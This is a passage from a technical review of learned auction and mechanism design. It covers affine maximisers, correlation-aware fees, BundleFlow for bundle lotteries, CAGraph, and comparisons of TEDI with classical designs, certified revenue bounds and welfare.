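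In any VCG mechanism with an imperfect algorithm, a truthful bidder's utility is the total value that the algorithm reaches, minus an amount the bidder cannot influence. A bidder's only reason to misreport is therefore to help the algorithm find a better outcome. The same holds for affine maximisers, with the weighted score in place of total value.

Nisan and Ronen prove that when bidders can attach any value to any bundle, such a mechanism is truthful only if, for all but a negligible set of types, its algorithm finds the exact best of all the outcomes it can ever produce. A designer may shrink the set of outcomes but must search it exactly. Lottery AMA and AMenuNet do this by comparing every entry on a list.

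Shrinking the set of outcomes can reduce welfare. Suppose there are two bidders and two goods, and the set lacks the outcome that gives good 1 to bidder A and good 2 to bidder B. If A wants only good 1 and B wants only good 2, a VCG auction over the remaining deterministic outcomes leaves one of them without the good it wants, although the other bidder doesn't want it. Nisan and Ronen prove that every truthful VCG mechanism that does not always maximise welfare has cases of this kind.

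A search over a continuum finds the maximum only approximately, so it cannot meet the affine maximisers' condition exactly. As with TEDI's solver, a small search error causes only a small loss of truthfulness. If the solver always returns an outcome whose score is within ε of the maximum W, bidder i gains at most ε/wᵢ from lying.

This bound holds even if the designer estimates W₋ᵢ poorly, as long as bidder i's report does not affect the estimate. The designer should not start the search for W₋ᵢ from the winning outcome, although that would save time, because the winning outcome depends on bidder i's report. If the search gets stuck near its starting point, bidder i could lower its payment by changing its report to move that point. An estimate that is too low also reduces the designer's revenue.

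With a concave boosting function, gradient ascent can make ε very small. Without concavity, it may stop at a local peak far below the best score, and the bound may be too large to be useful. For this case, Nisan and Ronen propose a "second chance" mechanism. Each bidder submits its type and an appeal function, which suggests altered reports for the algorithm to try. The designer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on the suggestions, and keeps the result with the highest total value under the original reports. A bidder that thinks a lie would help the algorithm can suggest the lie in its appeal and still report its true type.

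### Roberts's theorem and what affine maximisers miss

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, under certain conditions, every truthful mechanism chooses its outcomes as an affine maximiser does. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) lists the conditions: there are at least three outcomes, each bidder's value for each outcome can be any real number, the mechanism is deterministic, and every outcome is chosen for some combination of reports.

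Auctions do not meet the second condition because bidders care only about the goods they receive, place no negative value on them and assign zero value to receiving nothing. A bidder who also cared which rival won the other goods would come closer to Roberts's setting. Mechanisms with lotteries break the third condition. For auctions, *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* cites a weaker 2003 result by Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan that truthful auctions satisfying some further conditions are "almost" affine maximisers in a technical sense. Nisan and Ronen also point to truthful auctions from 2003 that are not affine maximisers.

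The fixed-order scheme, which offers a good to bidder A at 0.625 and then to bidder B at 0.5, is truthful but is not an affine maximiser. In an affine maximiser, when B would get the good in A's absence, a higher report from B raises W₋A and therefore A's price. Here A's price stays at 0.625 whatever B reports, so no weights and boosting function can reproduce the scheme. Excluding it loses the designer no revenue, because the second-price auction with a reserve is an affine maximiser and earns more.

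However, the optimal auction is sometimes outside the class. Suppose that B's value is uniform on [0, 1] and A's value is below t with probability t². B's virtual value is then 2t − 1 and A's is (3t² − 1)/(2t). Myerson's auction charges A about 0.577, 0.768 and 1 when B reports 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An affine maximiser's price for A must rise in a straight line over this range, and the line from 0.577 to 1 gives 0.789 when B reports 0.75. The difference is small, so the revenue loss is probably small too.

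*Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) shows that, on some restricted sets of values, every truthful mechanism that is also neutral, meaning that it does not favour any outcome by name, maximises a weighted sum of values. Without neutrality, some truthful mechanisms on these sets are not affine maximisers. The theorem helps a welfare-maximising designer more than a seller, since even a reserve price favours the outcome in which the seller keeps the good.

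### Correlated values

The loss can be much larger if bidders' values are correlated. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers one good and two bidders whose values are each uniform on [0, 1] and always add up to 1, so each bidder's report reveals the other's value. The best truthful auction offers each bidder the good at 1 minus the other's report. It gives the good to the bidder with the higher value and collects that whole value, 0.75 on average.

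A's price in this auction falls as B's report rises. In an affine maximiser, A's price for getting the good with certainty can only stay the same or rise as B's report rises, so no boosting function earns 0.75, whether it is defined on a list of outcomes or a continuum. VCG earns 0.25. Adding a reserve of 1/2 raises this to 0.5, since exactly one bidder is above the reserve and pays it.

Sun and colleagues prove that the optimal deterministic affine maximiser can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue. In their construction, bidder A's value v lies between ε and 1 with a density proportional to 1/v², so no fixed price earns more than ε. The other bidders' values are tiny, but v can be inferred from them. A designer who uses this information collects v in full, which averages ε ln(1/ε)/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01, this is 0.047, while a deterministic affine maximiser earns little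 more than 0.01. The share falls slowly as ε shrinks, reaching 10% only when ε is about 0.00005. For lists of lotteries, they prove that every finite list falls short of the optimum, but not that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Their remedy adds a fee cᵢ to each bidder's payment that depends only on the other bidders' reports. Bidders cannot influence their own fees, so the mechanism remains truthful. In the example, the designer can run a second-price auction and charge each bidder a fee of 1 − 2y if the rival's report y is below 1/2, and no fee otherwise. With values of 0.7 and 0.3, A pays 0.3 for the good and a fee of 0.4, a total equal to its value, and B pays nothing.

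However, a fee that is too high can leave a truthful bidder worse off than if they had stayed out. The ideal fee is the lowest utility that any possible type of the bidder would get from the affine maximiser, given the others' reports. Sun and colleagues train a small network to predict this fee and penalise negative utility. After training, they let any bidder with negative utility leave with nothing and pay nothing. This keeps the mechanism truthful, because a report that maximises a bidder's utility also maximises the larger of that utility and zero.

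Sun and colleagues tested the method, with this right to leave, on top of an affine maximiser with a learned list in 12 settings with correlated values. Revenue rose by 0.9% to 26.7%. The largest gain came with two bidders and five goods, where B's value for each good was (1 − A's value)/4 with probability 0.8. The smallest came with five bidders whose values were only weakly related. For two goods and two bidders whose values for each good add up to 1, they report revenue of 0.50 for VCG, 1.21 for the learned affine maximiser alone and 1.49 with the fees, against an optimum of 1.50. The learned affine maximiser often kept goods that it could have sold.

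The fees are separate from the boosting function, so a designer could also add them to NAM. They solve only part of the problem, because the affine maximiser still determines who gets the goods. With a single good, independent bidder values and a deterministic mechanism, the fees add no revenue, so they cannot help in the example with virtual values 2t − 1 and (3t² − 1)/(2t).

They also give bidders new reasons to collude, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with values of 0.7 and 0.3, B could report 0.5 instead of 0.3. A would still win but pay 0.5 and no fee, saving 0.2, and B would lose nothing by lying.

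## Auctions for bundles of many items

Most of the methods so far assume additive values, so a bidder's value for a lottery depends only on the chance of receiving each good. This is not true for a pair of gloves worth 1 together and nothing apart. Suppose an option gives each glove with probability 1/2. If one coin toss decides both gloves, the option is worth 1/2 to the bidder. If the designer tosses a separate coin for each glove, it is worth 1/4, and if the designer always hands over exactly one glove, it is worth nothing. The designer therefore has to specify the probability of each of the 2ᵐ − 1 non-empty bundles of m goods.

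### Pricing lotteries over bundles

A bidder's type is now a list of 2ᵐ − 1 bundle values. The bidder's expected value for a lottery over bundles is still the sum of each bundle's probability times its value, so the theory of truthful prices carries over. *Bundling Complements* (Zhong, 2026) gives the one-bidder version, in which a mechanism is truthful and individually rational exactly when the bidder's utility is non-negative and convex in the list of bundle values, with slopes that form a lottery over bundles. The designer can again use only convex prices.

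Auctions for bundles of many items are difficult because the price function must take one probability per bundle as input. That means 1,023 inputs for ten goods and about 10¹⁵ for 50. TEDI could not store even one linear piece of the function for 50 goods.

Some kinds of bundle values avoid this problem. In Zhong's model, a premium α multiplies the value of every bundle that contains certain core goods. If the core contains all m goods, a bidder with values t₁, …, tₘ for the single goods values a lottery at t₁y₁ + … + tₘyₘ, where yⱼ is the probability of getting good j in a smaller bundle plus α times the probability of getting all the goods. Two lotteries with the same y are worth the same to every type, so the designer can set the price as a convex function of y, which has only m entries. This simplification is not available when the values of different bundles can be unrelated.

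### How BundleFlow builds an option

*BundleFlow*, by Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and David Parkes, goes back to a list of K options and changes how the designer stores each one. An option has a price and a lottery over at most D bundles, with D = 8 by default. Instead of naming these bundles, the designer stores D starting points, each a list of m ordinary numbers, and a weight for each point. A differential equation then moves every starting point s₀ to a bundle:

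ds/dt = η(t) · Q(s₀) · s.

Here Q is a neural network that turns the starting point into an m × m matrix, and η is a small network that speeds the movement up or slows it down. When the movement ends, good j belongs to the bundle if the j-th number is at least 0.5. All options share the two networks. With 50 goods, an option takes 8 × 51 + 1 = 409 numbers, while a full list of bundle probabilities takes about 10¹⁵.

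If an option's starting points lead to bundles S₁, …, S_D, the bidder's utility from it is

a₁v(S₁) + … + a_Dv(S_D) − price,

where v(S) is the bidder's value for bundle S and a_d is the weight on bundle S_d. For example, an option might cost 50 and give goods 1 and 2 with probability 0.5, good 3 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. A bidder who values these bundles at 100 and 40 gets 50 + 12 − 50 = 12.

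The menu still has a finite number of options, each with a finite number of bundles, but the designer no longer has to choose the bundles in advance. A menu of 5,000 options can include 40,000 bundles, and training can in principle pick them from all 2ᵐ possible bundles. The mechanism can still lose revenue if the menu has too few options.

### Training in two stages

Training the equation and the prices together from the start would be hard, because most starting points would not lead to useful bundles. In the first stage, the designer therefore trains only Q and η, ignoring revenue. It draws a random starting point, rounds it to the nearest bundle, and adds a little noise to get a target. It then adjusts the networks so that the movement points straight from the start to the target. This is meant to let the paths reach bundles of every kind, even though there are too many to list.

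In the second stage, the designer freezes both networks and trains the prices, weights and starting points to maximise revenue, using the same softened choice as RochetNet. The gradient of revenue passes back through the frozen networks to the starting points.

The formula for the weights raises a doubt about this stage. *BundleFlow* sets

a_d = w_d · exp(−trace Q(s_d) · ∫η dt),

where w_d is the stored weight and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The exponential describes how the density of a continuous cloud of points changes as the movement spreads the cloud out. The second stage uses single points, and a point keeps its whole probability wherever it goes. The adjusted weights need not add up to 1, and the method as described has no step that rescales them. If they add up to more than 1, the bidder's computed value exceeds anything the designer can deliver.

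A small shift in a starting point usually leaves the rounded bundle unchanged, so in this formula the starting point gets its gradient only from the exponential. Training can therefore make an expensive option more attractive by inflating its weights. Using w_d directly could prevent this, but the starting points would then need another source of gradients.

### Why it stays truthful

The designer fixes the menu before the sale, so the menu principle still applies to bundle values, provided that the designer delivers the same lottery it used to calculate utility. If the lottery's weights add up to less than 1, the designer can assign the remaining probability to the empty bundle. If they add up to more than 1, it has to rescale them and recalculate the bidder's choice, which restores truthfulness but may change revenue.

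Each option contains only a few bundles, so the designer can compute expected values exactly. With a continuous distribution of starting points, the designer would have to estimate these values from samples. For a bundle worth 100 that a bidder receives with probability 1/2, an estimate from 100 samples has a standard error of 5, which is enough to give the bidder the wrong option and to let the bidder gain from a well-chosen misreport.

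Exactness still requires knowing the bidder's value for up to 40,000 bundles. This is easy in the experiments, where each bidder's values can be computed from a short list. A bidder whose values can't be summarised this way would have to answer very many questions or search the menu on its own.

### Tests on simulated bids

*BundleFlow* uses the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a program from 2000 that generates artificial bids. Each simulated bidder lists up to five bundles with values, and any larger bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. If a bidder lists only the bundle of goods 1 and 2, at 100, then goods 1, 2 and 3 together are also worth 100 to it, and good 1 alone is worth nothing. The researchers used 95,000 bidders for training and 5,000 for testing, in the two of the suite's five environments where computing which bids to accept takes longest.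 That difficulty comes from competing bids, so it matters little with one bidder.

The four baselines are:

- Grand-Bundle sells all goods together at the best single price.
- Big-Bundle fixes a list of the largest bundles and learns their prices.
- Small-Bundle does the same with the smallest bundles, plus the full set.
- Bundle-RochetNet learns a separate probability for each good and draws the goods independently, so it cannot express "both gloves or neither" as a lottery.

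The table shows revenue in the Regions environment with normally distributed values. Every method except Grand-Bundle had 5,000 options, or 20,000 for 150 goods.

| Method | 10 goods | 50 goods | 100 goods | 150 goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-Bundle | 143 | 319 | 305 | 310 |
| Big-Bundle | 182 | 460 | 307 | 312 |
| Small-Bundle | 182 | 342 | 303 | 315 |
| Bundle-RochetNet | 167 | 270 | 270 | 292 |
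| BundleFlow | 174 | 604 | 390 | 395 |

The headline figure of 2.23 times the baselines' revenue compares BundleFlow with Bundle-RochetNet at 50 goods, where Bundle-RochetNet earned less than a single price for everything. Across both environments and both value distributions, with 50 to 150 goods, BundleFlow earned 1.11 to 1.41 times as much as the best baseline. When bidders could list 10 to 50 bundles instead of five, it earned 1.30 to 1.65 times as much as the best baseline at 50 goods. With ten goods, where Big-Bundle and Small-Bundle could list every bundle, BundleFlow earned 3% to 9% less than the better of the two. The results for ten goods therefore show no sign of inflated weights, but no similar check exists for larger numbers of goods.

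The baselines are weak for these bidders. With 50 goods, each of Big-Bundle's options contains at least 47 of them, and each of Small-Bundle's contains either at most three or all 50. Selling only the full set can be optimal, but the conditions Zhong gives are demanding. They assume that the full set carries a premium α and that a regularity condition holds. If every type that values some good at its maximum then gets a positive surplus, selling only the full set is the unique optimum for every large enough α. Otherwise, it is suboptimal at every α.

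With uniform values, two goods pass this test, because the best price for the pair is 0.816α and type (1, 0) values it at α. Three goods fail, because the best price for the full set is about 1.16α and type (1, 0, 0), who values it at only α, does not buy. The designer can also sell good 1 alone at a price of 1 − ε. As ε shrinks, the number of new customers falls in proportion to ε, but the number who switch from the full set to good 1 falls in proportion to ε², so a small enough ε raises revenue. In CATS the full set carries no premium, and bidders differ mainly in which goods they want.

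None of the four baselines sets a separate price for each good, which would be an obvious comparison. At 30 per good, the bidder who wants goods 1 and 2 would buy them for 60, and 50 such prices would cover all 10¹⁵ bundles. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of BundleFlow's advantage a much simpler rule would achieve.

*BundleFlow* attributes its success to lotteries. In the 50-good setting above, revenue was 279 with one bundle per option, 590 with two, 604 with eight and 595 with 16. But selling only the full set earns 319, and a menu with one bundle per option could have done that. The jump from one bundle to two is therefore partly due to poor training in the one-bundle case, though randomising may also have helped.

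The number of options still matters in larger auctions. With two bundles per option, increasing the number of options from 1,250 to 10,000 raised revenue by 5% for 50 goods and by 29% for 100 goods.

BundleFlow also trained faster than Bundle-RochetNet. In the Arbitrary environment with normally distributed values, it converged in 17,000 to 21,000 iterations for 50 and 100 goods, while Bundle-RochetNet took 200,000. For 50 goods, training took 140 seconds instead of about 700. The detailed results above stop at 150 goods, but the NeurIPS 2025 version reports that BundleFlow scales to 500.

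### Several bidders

As of late 2026, BundleFlow still appears to be limited to one bidder, because GemNet's grid becomes far too large when each bundle has its own value. Researchers have instead handled several bidders by restricting prices or outcomes, or by accepting approximate truthfulness.

One approach visits the bidders in turn and posts a price for each remaining good. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Ravindranath and colleagues in which a network sets these prices from the current state of the auction. Bidders can have any valuation over bundles. The mechanism is truthful and never oversells, like the fixed-order sale of a single good. It earned up to 13% more than separate optimal auctions for each good. Each bidder faces only m prices, but these cannot depend on the reports of later bidders, and a bundle always costs the sum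 of its goods' prices.

*Automated Deterministic Auction Design with Objective Decomposition* (2024) instead trains a virtual valuations combinatorial auction, a restricted kind of affine maximiser, without lotteries. The boost for an outcome is the sum of one bonus per bidder, which depends only on the bundle that bidder receives. With three bidders and ten goods, the auction needs 3,072 bonuses instead of 1,048,576 separate boosts. The mechanism is exactly truthful and never allocates more than the supply, but the number of bonuses still doubles with every extra good.

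The most recent attempt, *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026), gives up exact truthfulness. It lists every bundle for every bidder and trains a network, CAGraph, with a RegretNet-style penalty on misreporting. For each good, the network divides one unit of probability among the bundles that contain it. It caps each bundle's probability at the smallest share the bundle receives from any of its goods, then divides that amount among the bidders, so the total probability of allocating a good never exceeds 1.

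With bundles, an outcome can be undeliverable even if each good's total probability is at most 1. Suppose bidder A receives goods 1 and 2 with probability 1/2, B receives goods 2 and 3 with probability 1/2, and C receives goods 1 and 3 with probability 1/2. Each good has a total probability of 1, but any two of these bundles overlap. The designer can therefore serve only one bidder at a time, so the three probabilities can sum to at most 1, not 1.5. Pham and colleagues approximate such outcomes by a lottery over deliverable allocations. They caution that the measured regret does not automatically apply to this lottery.

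The synthetic tests have two bidders and two to five goods. The largest gain comes with five goods, where one bidder tends to have much higher values than the other. CAGraph earned 12.12 in that setting, 73.5% more than VCG's 6.99, with a measured regret of 0.006. It earned 9% more than the best exactly truthful affine maximiser in the comparison, an auction with tuned boosts that earned 11.14. In a case study with four airlines and four slot times at Washington National Airport, the learned auctions earned up to 180% more than VCG.

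A result for additive values casts doubt on these gains. For two bidders and two uniform goods, CAGraph reports revenue of 1.111 with a regret of 0.008, but Jiang and colleagues proved that no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892 in this setting. At least 0.219 of CAGraph's revenue, just under a fifth, therefore depends on bidders reporting truthfully even when they could gain by lying. The 9% gain for bundles could have the same source, but Jiang and colleagues' upper bounds apply only to additive values, so they cannot settle whether it does.

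## Revenue and welfare compared with classical designs

Ma and colleagues compared TEDI with other learned rules and with three classical designs. Selling separately runs the best single-good auction for each good, which they worked out by hand. Bundling sells all the goods together, with a reserve price they tuned by grid search. The third design is VCG. When production costs money, their version of VCG picks the outcome with the highest total value after subtracting the cost, which keeps it truthful.

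Ma and colleagues varied the numbers of bidders and goods, the production costs and the distribution of values. They used three distributions: values uniform on [0, 1], values of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and values correlated across bidders. In the correlated case, they drew a centre between 0.25 and 0.75 for each good, then drew each bidder's value within 0.25 of that centre.

Ma and colleagues trained TEDI with the same settings and random seeds throughout. For GemNet and RegretNet, they adjusted both and reported the best run, which favours those two methods. TEDI still earned the most revenue of any truthful rule in ten of the 13 published settings. Selling the goods separately earned the most in both settings with goods worth 0 or 1, and GemNet earned the most in the smallest setting, with three bidders and two goods.

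### One bidder with uniform values

One of TEDI's ten wins, for one bidder and ten uniform goods, depends on which baselines the table includes. The published table leaves out the straight-jacket auction, which earned more than TEDI in Ma and colleagues' longer 2025 version. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2018), in *Duality and optimality of auctions for uniform distributions*, proved that this auction is optimal for up to six uniform goods and conjectured that it is optimal for any number.

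The auction has one price for each bundle size and no lotteries. With m goods, the designer sets the prices from the smallest bundle to the largest, choosing the price of r goods so that a bidder who could buy only from a fixed set of r goods would buy nothing with probability 1 − r/(m + 1). With two goods, a bidder limited to one of them must buy nothing with probability 2/3, so each single good costs 2/3. The pair then costs 0.862, and exactly a third of all types buy nothing. With ten goods, a single good costs 10/11 and one type in eleven buys nothing.

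| Uniform goods, one bidder | TEDI | MenuNet | Straight-jacket | Whole bundle | Separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5482 | 0.5475 | 0.5496 | 0.5441 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 3.4620 | 3.4472 | 3.4748 | 3.4477 | 2.5000 |
| 20 | 7.5245 | 7.5261 | 7.5629 | 7.5252 | 5.0000 |

Some of these differences are sampling noise. The exact optimum for two goods is 0.5492, so the straight-jacket figure of 0.5496 is slightly too high. With 20 goods, the best bundle price is about 8.15 and about 92% of types pay it. The standard error of mean revenue over the 262,144 test types is therefore about 0.004. The revenues of TEDI, MenuNet and the whole bundle differ by less than that, so they can't be ranked from the table. TEDI's shortfall of 0.013 against the straight-jacket auction at ten goods is about five standard errors, so it is probably real.

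Selling all the goods as a single bundle becomes harder to beat as goods are added. It collects 54% of the bidder's average total value with two goods, 69% with ten and 75% with 20. With ten goods, TEDI charges 3.94 for everything, between the single bundle's 3.90 and the straight-jacket auction's 3.99.

### Several bidders and production costs

The next table gives the designer's average profit. It leaves out RegretNet, whose profit depends on bidders not using profitable lies.

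| Bidders, goods | Values and costs | TEDI | GemNet | Lottery AMA | Separately | Whole bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | uniform, first copy costs 1 | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.221 | 0.260 | 0 |
| 3, 10 | uniform, first copy costs 1 | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 0.36 |
| 3, 20 | uniform, first copy costs 1 | 3.84 | 2.53 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 2.57 |
| 3, 30 | uniform, first copy costs 1 | 5.88 | 5.20 | 5.13 | 3.91 | 5.33 |
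| 3, 10 | uniform, each copy costs 0.5 | 2.20 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 1.88 | 0.47 |
| 3, 20 | uniform, each copy costs 0.5 | 4.66 | 1.85 | 0.49 | 3.75 | 0.67 |
| 3, 30 | uniform, each copy costs 0.5 | 7.19 | 2.16 | 0.40 | 5.62 | 0.81 |
| 10, 10 | uniform, each copy costs 0.5 | 7.31 | 4.68 | below 0 | 6.25 | 1.58 |
| 3, 10 | 0 or 1, first copy costs 1 | 5.81 | 1.33 | 1.81 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 3, 10 | correlated, first copy costs 1 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
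| 3, 10 | correlated, each copy costs 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 1.19 | 0.33 |

When goods are worth 0 or 1, selling each at a price of 1 is still optimal with these production costs. With three bidders and ten goods, the designer takes in 15 on average and spends 8.75 on production, which leaves 6.25. TEDI's softened choice pushes its prices slightly below 1, and production costs magnify the relative loss. A 3% discount would reduce revenue by 0.45, enough to explain the whole gap between TEDI's 5.81 and the optimal 6.25. With one bidder and no production costs, the same kind of discount lowers TEDI's revenue by less than 2% (4.91 against 5.00).

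A bidder's total value for ten goods has a standard deviation of 0.65 when values are correlated, compared with 0.91 when they are independent and uniform. A single price for many goods can therefore be closer to what most bidders would pay. TEDI earned 50% more than separate selling when only the first copy cost money, and 19% more when every copy did.

If every copy costs 0.5 and there is no other cost, serving one bidder does not affect the cost of serving another. The bidders therefore do not compete, and the designer faces the same one-bidder problem for each of them. Consistent with this, TEDI earned 0.733 per bidder with three bidders and 0.731 with ten.

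Ma and colleagues did not include the two-part tariff, a good classical solution to this one-bidder problem. The bidder pays an entry fee and can then buy any goods at a fixed price each. For example, the designer could charge 0.6 per good and set the entry fee at 0.5 with ten goods on sale, 1.1 with 20 and 1.6 with 30.

| Goods, three bidders | Separately | TEDI | Two-part tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
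| 10 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 4.66 | 4.79 |
| 30 | 5.62 | 7.19 | 7.57 |

With 30 goods, about 89% of bidders pay the fee, and they buy 12.5 goods each on average. The designer earns the 1.6 fee plus 0.1 per good from each of them, which averages 1.6 + 12.5 × 0.1 = 2.85, or about 2.52 per bidder overall.

The tariff earns the same as TEDI at ten goods and 5% more at 30. TEDI's network can represent the tariff exactly, as 0.6 times the sum of the probabilities plus the fee times the largest probability. The shortfall therefore comes from training, and it grows with the number of goods. TEDI passes the test of at least doubling its profit when the number of goods doubles, but this comparison shows that its share of the optimum shrinks.

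TEDI also falls short of the optimum when only the first copy costs money. Suppose the designer offers each of three bidders all 30 goods for 12.9 and produces them only if all three accept. This rule is truthful because a bidder's report affects whether it accepts but not its price. A bidder's total value averages 15 with a standard deviation of 1.58, so each accepts with probability 0.91 and all three accept with probability 0.75. When they do, the designer collects 38.7 and spends 30, for an average profit of 6.5 over all cases. TEDI earned 5.88, which is at most 90% of the optimum.

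With 20 goods, the same design earns about 3.7 at a price of 8.5, slightly less than TEDI's 3.84. With ten goods, it earns about 1.4 at a price of 4.2, well below TEDI's 1.73. So TEDI's advantage over good classical designs is clearest at around ten goods, where the total value is still too uncertain for a single price to work well. Profits in the whole-bundle column are lower because Ma and colleagues tuned only one reserve price, which does not find the best way to sell a bundle to several bidders who share its cost.

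### Procurement as an auction in disguise

In Ma and colleagues' procurement experiments with ten goods and three sellers, separate auctions earned 5.31 and VCG earned 5.00. Both figures match those for unit-supply auctions with three bidders and ten goods, because the two problems are the same.

A seller whose cost of supplying a good is c can be treated as a bidder who values the contract at 1 − c. These values are uniform on [0, 1] if the costs are. A seller who supplies a good for a payment q in effect pays 1 − q for the contract. The buyer's payoff is the sum of these payments, minus 1 for every unit it buys beyond the first. The buyer's problem is therefore the unit-supply auction with an overselling penalty of κ = 1.

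Any truthful unit-supply auction can therefore serve as a procurement rule with the same payoff. AMenuNet, the affine maximiser of Duan and colleagues, never allocates a good twice, and it earned 5.59 in the corresponding auction, more than TEDI's 5.51. Lottery AMA earned 5.35 with 4,096 candidate outcomes in Duan and colleagues' tests, but 5.15 with 1,352 in those of Ma and colleagues. TEDI's lead over the learned baselines in this setting thus depends on which versions of them it is compared with.

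No such equivalence is available for the divisible goods, where additional units still have some value. With ten of these goods, TEDI earned 9% more than separate auctions, and with 20 it earned 12% more.

### Certified upper bounds

Under unit supply, the optimal revenue is mostly unknown, so comparing auctions shows which one earns more but not how far each falls short of the optimum. Jiang and colleagues address this with an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction.

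Their method attaches a non-negative multiplier to each truthfulness constraint. In a truthful mechanism, the bidder's loss from lying is at least zero, so adding each loss times its multiplier to revenue never lowers the total. The highest value of this sum over all mechanisms, truthful or not, is therefore an upper bound on truthful revenue. The bound is finite only if the payments cancel out, which happens when the multipliers form a flow in which each type sends out its own probability plus whatever it receives from other types.

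Suppose one bidder values one good at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with equal probability, and each type is tempted to report the next value down. Each type passes a flow to the type below, equal to its own probability plus any flow it receives from above. Types 1, 0.75 and 0.5 therefore pass down 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A type's virtual value is its value minus a correction, which is the flow it receives times the step of 0.25, divided by its own probability. The virtual values are 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 from the highest type to the lowest. Serving only the types with positive virtual values gives 0.375 on average, which is the upper bound on expected revenue. A price of 0.5 earns this amount, so the bound is tight on this grid.

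The grid rounds continuous values up, so 0.375 overstates the true optimum of 0.25. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues prove that they can subtract the amount of rounding from each virtual value. In the example, this lowers the bound to 0.3125, and a grid with steps of 0.1 lowers it to 0.275.

With several bidders and goods, the best flow is hard to find, so a neural network generates one for each combination of the rivals' reports. For each type, the network outputs the share of flow sent to every other type, and a system of linear equations turns these shares into flows that balance. The resulting bound is valid for any network parameters, and training serves only to tighten it. TEDI's network, in turn, gives a truthful mechanism for any parameters.

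| Uniform values, two goods | Separately | GemNet | Upper bound | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| 3 bidders | 1.063 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 1.111 |

According to Jiang and colleagues' figures, GemNet is within 1.8% of the bound for two bidders and within 3.7% for three. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the bound is computed on a grid. For one bidder and two goods, where the optimum is 0.549, the bound was 0.558 with 50 steps per good and 0.552 with 200. The two-bidder bound also used 50 steps, and was lower than the 0.912 obtained with 25.

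The bound also implies that a truthful auction, learned or not, can earn at most 7% more than separate Myerson auctions with two bidders, and about 5% more with three. GemNet already earns 5% more with two bidders and 1.6% more with three. RegretNet's revenue is above the bound for two bidders, so at least part of it comes from violations of truthfulness. Its revenue for three bidders is below the bound, so we can't tell from the bound whether violations contribute in that case too.

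For goods with two possible values, Jiang and colleagues compared both their bound and GemNet's revenue with Yao's exact solution. In all seven cases, the bound matched the optimum to four decimal places, and GemNet came within 0.001 of it. For two bidders with values drawn from a Beta(1, 2) distribution, where low values are more likely than high ones, Jiang and colleagues' figure of 0.588 applies only to the gridded problem. GemNet earned 0.558 in this setting, and the difference includes rounding error.

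The bound can also be used to check NAM's 2.4% gain over the best known deterministic auctions for two bidders and two goods. If Ma measured the gain with uniform values, the deterministic auction earned at most 0.871, because a 2.4% gain on anything higher would exceed the bound of 0.892. A 2.4% gain on GemNet's 0.876 would therefore be impossible. The affine maximisers of Tang and Sandholm earned exactly 0.871, but a 2.4% gain on them would put NAM at the bound, which is probably somewhat loose. A weaker benchmark or a different distribution seems more likely.

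### Welfare

VCG maximises welfare for every distribution of values, so a learned rule can at best match it. A designer who wants revenue gives up some welfare by withholding goods from bidders who value them above cost. A calculation for one bidder and ten goods with uniformly distributed values shows that the size of this loss depends on the design.

| Design | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
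| VCG (goods are free) | 0 | 5.00 |
| Each good at 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| Whole bundle at 3.90 | 3.45 | 4.60 |

Higher revenue does not always mean lower welfare. The bundle earns more than separate prices and also loses less welfare, because only about 12% of buyer types refuse it, and those types have low total values.

Ma and colleagues report only the designer's payoff, so the welfare of TEDI's mechanisms is unmeasured. It is at least as high as the profit, since truthful bidders never lose by taking part. For 30 goods with copies that cost 0.5, TEDI's welfare is therefore at least 64% of the maximum. The two-part tariff achieves about 90% of maximum welfare, and separate prices of 0.75 achieve 75%. Kong and colleagues did track welfare inside CITransNet, but they used it to interpret the network's features.

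VCG can lose money when production is costly. Suppose a good costs 1 to produce, copies are free, and three bidders have uniform values. VCG produces the good whenever the values add up to at least 1, which happens five times in six. Each bidder pays only the part of the cost that the others' values do not cover, which is often zero. Payments total 0.25 on average, while production costs 0.83. The designer therefore loses 0.58 per good, or 5.8 on ten goods, while achieving the maximum welfare of 0.54 per good.

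A designer who must break even can share the cost equally instead. The designer produces the good for all three bidders if each will pay 1/3, or otherwise for two bidders if both will pay 1/2. This rule is truthful, never loses money and achieves welfare of 0.42 per good, or 78% of the maximum. With 30 goods, the designer can do better by offering each bidder all 30 together for a price of 10. All three accept more than 99% of the time, and welfare is about 92% of the maximum.

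Ma and colleagues' framework can also use welfare as the designer's objective, but all their experiments maximise the designer's own payoff. Training for welfare alone would reproduce VCG's prices, which a formula already gives. Learning could help more when the designer must cover its costs, because the best truthful rule then has no general formula.

Another use is to return VCG's payments to the bidders when the designer wants them to keep as much value as possible. Like Sun and colleagues' fees, a rebate that depends only on the other bidders' reports preserves truthfulness. With one good and three bidders, the designer can give each bidder a third of the revenue that a second-price auction among the other two would raise. For uniform values, VCG collects 0.5 on average and returns 0.33 in rebates, which never exceed the payments. With many goods, effective rebate formulas are harder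 to find by hand. A network could learn them without any risk to truthfulness, but it would need a safeguard against paying out more than VCG collects.

### Guarantees that learned rules lack

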